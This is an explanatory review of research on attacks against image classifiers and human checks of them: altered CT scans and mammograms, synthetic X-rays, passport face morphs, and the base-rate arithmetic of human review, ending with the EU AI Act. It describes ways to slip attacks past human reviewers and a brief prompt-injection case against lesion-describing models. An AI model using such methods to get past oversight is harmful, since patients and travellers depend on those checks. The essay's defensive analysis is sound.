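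### Reading a false scan correctly

If faint noise makes a classifier report cancer in a healthy breast, a radiologist can see that there is no tumour and overrule it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* and study a harder case, in which a program adds a tumour to a scan or removes one. A radiologist who reads the altered scan correctly will then give the wrong diagnosis, so someone has to detect the alteration to protect the patient.

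In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a program that alters CT scans of the lungs, which are three-dimensional images made from stacks of X-ray slices. The program cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. The team trained one network on tumour-sized nodules and another on tissue with only tiny harmless ones. The program then adds grain to match the scan's own and pastes the cube back. Because it needs no human help, malware could run it before a radiologist opens the file. In a security test at a working hospital, the team intercepted and altered scans on the internal network.

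Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that a program had altered 60 of them. They found cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy, though the paper's detailed counts give 90% for removals. On the 20 unaltered scans, they made only one mistake in 60 diagnoses. The more experienced radiologists also tended to rate the added tumours as more malignant. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise where the program had removed a tumour.

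The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, which match an average that includes the screening software as a fourth reader. Each of the radiologists' percentages comes from only 15 answers, but the difference makes sense, because a suspicious reader can examine an added tumour, while a removed one leaves ordinary-looking lung that could be anywhere. Between them, the radiologists identified two removals and wrongly suspected five others.

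Radiologists could catch cruder manipulations. When the team pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist spotted all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

The screening software, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, found cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had tumours removed, although the paper's text says the attack fooled it every time. It did about as badly as the radiologists, largely because both judged the lungs by what the scans showed.

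### Five radiologists and a fake mammogram

Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to tell mammograms with cancer from those without, then trained two networks to make healthy images look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. The classifier correctly labeled 363 of the 438 original test images. Altering those 363 images changed the label on 251 of them (69.1%). The label changed on 42 of the 44 cancerous images and 209 of the 319 healthy ones.

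The classifier was better at sorting the altered images by what they were meant to show than at sorting the originals by their true class. Given a random cancer image and a random healthy one, it would score the cancer image higher 82% of the time for originals and 94% of the time for altered images, labelled by what they were meant to show. It therefore seems to have responded mostly to the apparent presence or absence of tumours in the altered images, rather than to a quirk that people would ignore.

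Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real, without having to diagnose them. They began with 100 images that they knew were genuine. The next 100 were also genuine, but the radiologists weren't told this, and three of the five doubted at least 40% of them. They then judged 436 images, half of them altered. For training, they studied 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its altered copy and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images, again half altered. In the table, a radiologist "doubted" a genuine image by calling it fake or answering "unsure".

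| Experience | Altered images caught before training | After | Genuine images doubted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

The most experienced radiologist caught the fewest altered images before training, and the one with seven years of experience caught the most. Experience did not guarantee success in this group, but five people are too few to show how it affects detection.

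Training affected the radiologists very differently. The one with 12 years of experience caught many more fakes, with almost no increase in the genuine images doubted. The one with 13 years caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes but also doubted 16 points more of the genuine images, which suggests greater suspicion rather than a better ability to tell them apart. After training, the newest radiologist doubted genuine images more often than altered ones. On average, the share of fakes caught rose from 46% to 49%, while the share of genuine images doubted rose from 17% to 22%.

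Zhou and colleagues view the training more favourably, saying it helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside. They also note that the radiologists were only shown examples and weren't told what to look for. Better teaching might help more. The radiologists also worked with images at roughly half their usual resolution or less, and without the patient's history or earlier scans.

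### Newer fakes and newer models

The classifiers in both studies are now outdated. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current commercial models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers erased the lesion from 219 medical images, including X-rays, colonoscopy pictures and brain scans, and asked the models questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The models still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the edited images.

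An attacker who removed a lesion would therefore often fail to change these models' answers, but that doesn't mean the models detected the attack. Some erasures may have left traces of disease, since specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they checked. But the models still reported the lesion on 43% of the 20 accepted images. They also reported lesions on 9% to 31% of unedited images that had none, so they probably relied partly on the question or the surrounding anatomy. A small model that the team trained on erased images reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. Its answers matched the images more closely, which doctors usually want, but this would also make it easier to mislead by removing a tumour.

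General-purpose image generators can now produce a whole X-ray from a written request. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from a North American radiology society, describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. They first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew, their average accuracy at telling real from fake was 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

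Years of experience again made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The four AI models in the study scored between 57% and 85%, but all date from 2025 or earlier. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays, so the fakes depicted disease convincingly.

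*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent generators. Four radiologists judged 320 genuine chest X-rays of sick patients and 1,280 generated ones. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the genuine X-rays. They caught 56% of the fakes generated from text alone, but only 34% of those generated from text and a healthy person's X-ray. A fake based on a real patient's scan, which an attacker in a hospital could use, may therefore be harder to catch than one made from text alone.

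Researchers are also building software to detect these fakes. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. In *MedForge* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues assembled a large collection of scans with lesions added or removed, covering 19 conditions, and trained a detector that also generates explanations for its decisions.

### One passport for two faces

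A face morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how criminals could use one. Someone with a clean record applies for a passport with a morph of their own face and the face of an accomplice who is barred from travel. If the passport office accepts the photograph, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The photograph may resemble each of them closely enough to pass checks by a border officer or a face-recognition program.

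People recognise familiar faces very well but make many mistakes with strangers' faces. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained passport officers did no better than university students with strangers' faces.

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people at a university to play passport officers. The participants compared photographs of travellers with passport photographs and said whether each pair matched. Nobody told them that some of the passport photographs were morphs. They accepted 68% of the morphs that blended the traveller's face equally with someone else's, but only 8% of the photographs of a different person.

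The team then explained morphing to 42 other people, showed them examples, told them to look for signs such as "the ghost outline of another face", and added "morph" as a possible answer. These participants accepted only 21% of the half-and-half morphs as a match. Each person saw only seven of these morphs, and the share they identified as morphs ranged from 14% to 100%. People who spotted more morphs also tended to be better at noticing when two ordinary photographs showed different people, but not at confirming that two showed the same person. A smartphone's face unlock at the time accepted morphs about as often as these participants did.

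A more careful forger would remove the ghost outlines. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) used morphs that specialists had retouched by hand. Some were also printed and scanned, which hides traces further. The study tested 469 professionals, mostly government employees, including border guards, passport and visa staff, and document examiners. Each saw 400 pairs of photographs, one trusted and one that might be a morph.

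The professionals averaged 64.1% correct, with scores from 19.75% to 99.5%, while 103 students averaged 56.9%. Specialists in comparing faces did best, averaging 72.6%, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%. But people with more than five years of training in facial examination averaged 62.5%, almost the same as professionals with none (62.8%). The specialists' advantage may come from daily practice or from who chooses the job, rather than from the length of their training.

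Being quick to suspect a morph would raise someone's score on this test, regardless of how well they could tell morphs from real photographs, because 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph, according to the published counts. The professionals caught between 61% and 65% of morphs, depending on how the team processed the images, but also flagged about 37% of the genuine pairs.

Accuracy rose steadily during the test, from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that practice with many examples helps. Practice may have helped, but participants also saw their scores along the way, and anyone who realised that nearly every pair contained a morph would have scored higher without getting better at detecting morphs. The earlier study by Kramer and colleagues found no discernible gain from a training session.

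In a second task, 410 of the professionals judged single photographs without a comparison image and averaged 59.0% accuracy. Printed and scanned photographs were especially hard. People called 68% of the morphs fake, but also 60% of the genuine photographs.

Godage and colleagues report in their abstract that people did worse than all four programs in the study, but one program labeled every photograph a morph, so it was no better than guessing. The best program for pairs did far better than people, catching every morph and wrongly flagging only 4% to 6% of the genuine photographs.

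Software does less well on morphs made with tools it wasn't trained on. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2025 that the best programs for single photographs can catch up to 100% of morphs if they were trained on morphs from the same tool, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs. With an unfamiliar tool, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. Programs that also use a trusted photograph are more consistent, and the best catch 72% to 90%. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* described a leading program of this kind that caught about 72% at the same false alarm rate.

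### Why a trained eye is not enough

Familiarity with forgeries seems to help people catch them more than a radiologist's knowledge of disease or a passport officer's knowledge of faces, because a good forger reproduces what disease looks like and a retouched morph is a plausible face. Godage and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14 people who knew morphs very well detected them with 97% accuracy, compared with 79% for 42 people who did not, although some of the morphs were relatively easy to spot. This familiarity could become outdated as forgers change their tools, as happens with detection software trained on only one tool.

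A second image can help if it shows what the forger changed. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, their guidance for passport and border agencies, Ngan and Grother (2025) advise examiners to look for a scar, a mole or an ear shape that appears in only one of the two photographs. Godage and colleagues found slightly higher scores with a trusted photograph, but the tasks with and without it used different pictures and proportions of morphs, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Wang and colleagues showed radiologists the fakes they had missed beside genuine X-rays of the same disease. The radiologists then caught more of them, but they had to pick one of the two images as the fake.

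Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scans, but the studies of altered scans did not provide them. An earlier scan that shows a tumour could reveal that an attacker removed it from the new one. Earlier scans help less with detecting an added tumour, because real tumours also appear between scans.

Warnings had the clearest effect, reducing the share of morphs that people accepted from 68% to 21% and the share of added lung tumours that misled radiologists from 99% to 60%. But like the lay viewers in earlier studies, these people had just heard about the attack and saw far more fakes than they would at work. Suspicion can also lead experts to doubt genuine images, as the three radiologists did with so many mammograms.

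How suspicious radiologists should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Zhou and colleagues think that checking a few more genuine mammograms may be acceptable, since missing a fake could harm a patient. But their radiologists doubted 17% of genuine images even before training, and an examination can include four images, so they might question far more than 17% of examinations. Mirsky and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that a radiologist who knows they are often wrong about tampering may decide not to report a suspicion at all.

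Almost every traveller at a border is honest. A program with a 1% false alarm rate would stop 100 of every 10,000 honest travellers, while officers who flagged genuine photographs as often as those studied by Godage and colleagues would stop about 3,700. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency set its software to flag no more photographs a day than its staff can investigate, even though it will then miss some morphs.

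Closer inspection may not show whether a suspicious photograph has been manipulated, so the guidance recommends taking a new one under supervision where possible or, better still, never letting applicants supply their own. For hospitals, Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature to each scan, so that software can check whether anyone has changed the file since.

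## How much protection does a human check give a classifier under attack?

Most of the experiments so far measured how well people judge an input that a researcher has put in front of them. In a working system, a human check stops an attack only if all of these things happen:

1. The input reaches a person.
2. The person sees what the machine saw.
3. The person judges it independently of the machine.
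4. The person disagrees with the machine's answer, or at least suspects the input.
5. The person can act in time.

If each of the five steps worked for 90% of the inputs that reached it, the check would stop 59% of attacks (0.9⁵). If one step always fails, the check stops nothing, however good the person is at the others. The detection and labelling rates in earlier sections mostly describe the fourth step.

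### One attack in 72 alarms

When attacks are rare, most of a reviewer's alarms can be false even if the reviewer detects most attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier processes 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. A reviewer checks every image, detects 70% of the adversarial ones and has a false alarm rate of 5%, which is lower than nearly every rate researchers have measured in lay people or professionals. The reviewer raises 70 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so only about one alarm in 72 is a real attack. The reviewer misses the other 30 attacks.

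In general, if a share p of the inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table changes only p and keeps the same reviewer.

| Adversarial inputs in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 4,950 | 12% |
| 50,000 | 35,000 | 2,500 | 93% |

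The last row resembles a typical experiment, in which half of the images are altered. A participant there is right nearly every time they suspect an image, but the same person at work would be wrong 71 times out of 72 and might soon stop reporting anything.

A second reviewer labels every image, with 95% accuracy, instead of looking for tampering. If the attacks don't make images harder for people to label, this reviewer catches about 95 of the 100. If the classifier labelled the unaltered images correctly, the reviewer also wrongly disagrees with it on nearly 5,000 of them, and someone has to settle each disagreement. Relabelling catches more attacks than looking for tampering, with about the same number of false alarms, and would also catch many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. But at ten seconds an image, either reviewer would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, to check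 every image.

Attackers who can keep trying have better odds than these single-attempt figures. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of getting past the first reviewer, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Against the second reviewer, 14 attempts give roughly an even chance.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Few organisations can pay people to check every input. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a compromise in which the system automatically accepts the classifier's high-confidence answers and people handle the rest. This works for ordinary errors to the extent that the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

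An attacker can avoid the human check by making the classifier confident in a wrong answer. The simple linear classifier from the beginning gives an image a score of 50. Moving a third of the pixel values by one level brings the score down to about zero, where the classifier is undecided. Moving two thirds of them brings it to about −50, which makes the classifier as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. An attacker who stops at the first wrong answer produces a doubtful case that goes to a person, but pushing the score a little further avoids this. Classifiers were about 99% confident when they labeled a banana with a sticker beside it a "toaster", and AlexNet was about as confident when it put fooling images into familiar classes.

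In the invented example, suppose people review only the 10,000 images on which the classifier is least confident. If the attacker has made the classifier confident about all 100 adversarial images, reviewers see none of them, so their skill makes no difference. If people instead review 10,000 images chosen at random, they see about ten adversarial ones, and the first reviewer catches about seven. Random checks are inefficient for finding ordinary errors, but an attacker can't avoid them by raising the classifier's confidence.

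Some defences treat low confidence as a sign of an attack, on the assumption that adversarial inputs leave a classifier less certain than normal inputs do. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), attackers can easily evade these defences by designing inputs that also reduce the measured uncertainty.

Attackers can also manipulate confidence without changing any labels. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) moves correctly classified images closer to the point where their label would change, and misclassified ones further from it. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. But people who review low-confidence images now spend their time confirming correct answers while the errors go unchecked. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) covers related attacks that make a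 classifier overconfident, underconfident or confident at random.

Other systems use a separate program to decide whether the classifier or a particular expert should handle each input. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) showed that small perturbations can fool this program too. An attacker can send inputs to an expert who is bad at them, or overload one expert with work. In an example from the paper, the attacker steers cases to a doctor who is a business partner and earns a fee for each one. The paper also presents a defence that held up well against these attacks in the team's tests.

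A designer could send more inputs to people by letting the classifier decline anything suspicious. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that this involves a trade-off between robustness to attacks and performance on ordinary inputs, whatever rule the designer uses for declining inputs.

### People and classifiers judging the same attacked pictures

When an input does reach a person, that person often sees the machine's answer too. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people recruited online saw photographs with the label the classifier ResNet-34 had given each one and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. A third of the photographs were adversarial, at ε = 16, and participants did not know which. The only adversarial photographs the team included were ones the classifier got wrong, so the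 classifier alone would have scored 0% on them.

People who saw the label and the confidence score rejected about 71% of the wrong labels on attacked ImageNet photographs. A second group also saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class, as measured by the classifier, and rejected 75%. An attack that always fooled the classifier therefore got past both the classifier and the person only 25% to 29% of the time. Eleven machine-learning researchers, who also saw similar photographs or heat maps, did about as well as the lay people, rejecting 79 of 110 wrong labels.

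That is substantial protection, but less than one might expect, given that people can normally name what a perturbed picture shows. One reason is probably that the attacker's label was often close to the truth. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a "lorikeet", and both are colourful birds. A person checking that label may accept it, even if they would never accept "toaster".

People had similar trouble in the dogs-only half of the study, where they judged labels such as "Gordon setter". The published averages imply that they rejected about 68% of the wrong labels on attacked dog photographs when they saw only the label and the confidence score, but 58% when they also saw similar photographs. The similar photographs often showed a breed that lay people couldn't tell from the right one, so they seemed to confirm the classifier's mistake. Explanations in general carry this risk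 when the reviewer doesn't know the subject well.

On unaltered photographs, people who saw only the label and the confidence score also rejected about 14% of the classifier's correct answers for ImageNet photographs and about 25% for dog photographs, although the researchers had deliberately included many hard ones. On a more typical mix of dog photographs, people working with the classifier generally did worse than a simple rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence.

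People missed the classifier's confident errors most often. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, they rejected 79% of wrong labels when the classifier's confidence was below 30%, but only 43% when it was 80% or more. Seeing a high confidence score may have persuaded some of them to accept the label. But many of the photographs with confident errors could reasonably have had more than one label, so some people may have been right to accept a label that was counted as wrong.

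*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reports a similar overall figure from an earlier test. Stock and Cisse attacked a larger network, ResNet-101, and asked online workers whether the network's new label for each attacked picture was relevant. The workers agreed with 22% of the labels. Some of that agreement was justified, because a photograph often shows several things. For example, the attack changed "jeep" to "ambulance" on a picture of a jeep with a red cross on it.

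When the workers saw only the parts of the picture that had led the network to its answer, they agreed with that answer 31% of the time. Such agreement weakens a human check, because people who find the attacker's label plausible won't overrule it. Stock and Cisse regard it as a benefit, since showing users those parts as an explanation makes the network's mistakes look more reasonable.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

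Neither study had a group that judged the attacked pictures without seeing the machine's label, so their results can't show how many people accepted a wrong label because they had seen it and how many would have made the same mistake without it.

The evidence on ordinary machine errors is better. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the tool's answers.

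Radiologists who saw the tool's flags from the start reported flagged findings 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who first made up their own minds. When the tool was wrong about findings that experts usually agree on, the first group was right 62% of the time and the second 66%. With so few participants, this difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

The clearest sign that the tool swayed radiologists comes from its red flag, which appeared whenever its confidence in a finding reached 60%. The X-ray evidence for a finding at 59% should be much the same as for one at 60%. Yet radiologists who saw the tool's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The flag itself therefore seems to have changed some diagnoses, mostly for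 findings that were not dangerous to the animal.

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the tool's took no more time, but it made the tool less useful. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the tool's, including about one in twenty of the answers that differed from it. This reluctance to change answers would be less of a problem in a security check, which aims to find disagreements rather than settle them immediately. The system could hide the machine's label, record the person's, and send any mismatch to someone else.

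Various studies have found that medical professionals are also prone to follow incorrect suggestions from algorithms, especially when they have little information with which to question them, according to *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023).

Knowing the subject seems to help. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people rated their trust in AI answers that came with explanations. When they relied on what they already knew, their ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. When they relied on a general trust in AI, their ratings were similar for both. The wrong answers came with misleading explanations rather than perturbed inputs, but a reviewer judging a classifier's label faces a similar choice about what to rely on.

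### The case for a human check

The best argument for human review is that an attacker must fool both the classifier and a person, who have different weaknesses. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks that fool the model are "only halfway successful", because the wrong answer must still become the final decision. They add that an analysis that ignores human efforts to correct a machine will overstate the damage an attacker can cause.

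Having to satisfy a person can make an attack much harder. The attack on film reviews that Morris and colleagues restricted to close synonyms and correct grammar, for example, seldom worked any more. Frequent attacks may also defeat themselves. Fan and colleagues argue that people stop relying on a system after seeing it make a few conspicuous errors, and an attack on a system that nobody relies on has no effect. (The organisation then also loses whatever the system was good for.)

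A human check adds more protection when the person and the classifier make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who is right 95% of the time would be right on 95% of the classifier's errors. But in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first were right 94% of the time when the tool was right and only 66% of the time when it was wrong. They hardly ever changed their answers after seeing the tool's, so the gap arose because the same cases were hard for both, not because the tool influenced them.

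A human check is more useful against small perturbations, because they can make the machine fail on a photograph that almost anyone can label. But an attacker who knows that a person will check the result can choose a harder photograph, such as one of a dog breed that most people can't name or a face that the reviewer has never seen.

### The case against relying on one

Volume is one objection to human checks, since one reviewer in the invented example needs seven weeks to look at 100,000 images. Speed is a separate problem. Drawing on earlier research, Fan and colleagues write that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI's answer even when much is at stake, and give driving and emergency medicine as examples. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with brief glimpses suggests that quick judgements may also be less reliable in themselves.

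An attacker can also wait until a system has performed well for a while, when people check it less carefully and a serious error is more likely to get through. Fan and colleagues simulated this and found that a few well-timed attacks can do more damage than frequent ones. The simulation assumed a particular pattern for how trust rises and falls, so it shows that such an attack is possible, but not how well it would work on real reviewers.

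The most serious objection to relying on a human check is that people can't see some attacks, such as hidden text in a manuscript, no matter how much time or skill they have. Even when a person can see everything relevant, the machine's output may not show that anything is wrong. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested models that describe photographs of skin lesions, using inputs that contained hostile instructions. Accuracy on the diagnosis fell by about 60 percentage points, while average accuracy on seven other details changed by only 1.6 points. A doctor who checked the report for consistency would find a sensible description with the wrong diagnosis, though one who examined the lesion independently might still disagree.

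Few researchers have studied how these problems combine. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial inputs from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Nine is probably an undercount, because automatic filters did most of the sorting, but most researchers clearly test the machine alone.

On the present evidence, a human check helps most when the classes are familiar, the reviewer has time and sees the same input as the machine, and there are few enough inputs for people to look at all of them. A hospital that double-checks a few dozen scans a day could meet most of those conditions. On a website that receives millions of images, a human check can protect only the small share that people see.

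### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in *Article 14* and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in *Article 15*. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses, such as some in border control, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may also reduce the bias less than a change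 in procedure would, such as recording the person's answer before showing them the machine's.

These duties correspond to the last three steps of the chain. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, but it sets no minimum for the number of inputs a person must see or for the detection rate.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two people each independently caught 70% of false matches, together they would catch 91%. The gain would be smaller for a face that closely resembles the wrong person, because both people would tend to make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

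Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly requires providers, where appropriate, to take technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A natural adversarial example, which nobody designed, would more likely fall under the separate duty to make systems resilient to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness.

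Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, so a provider probably can't use a human reviewer in place of the technical measures.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.
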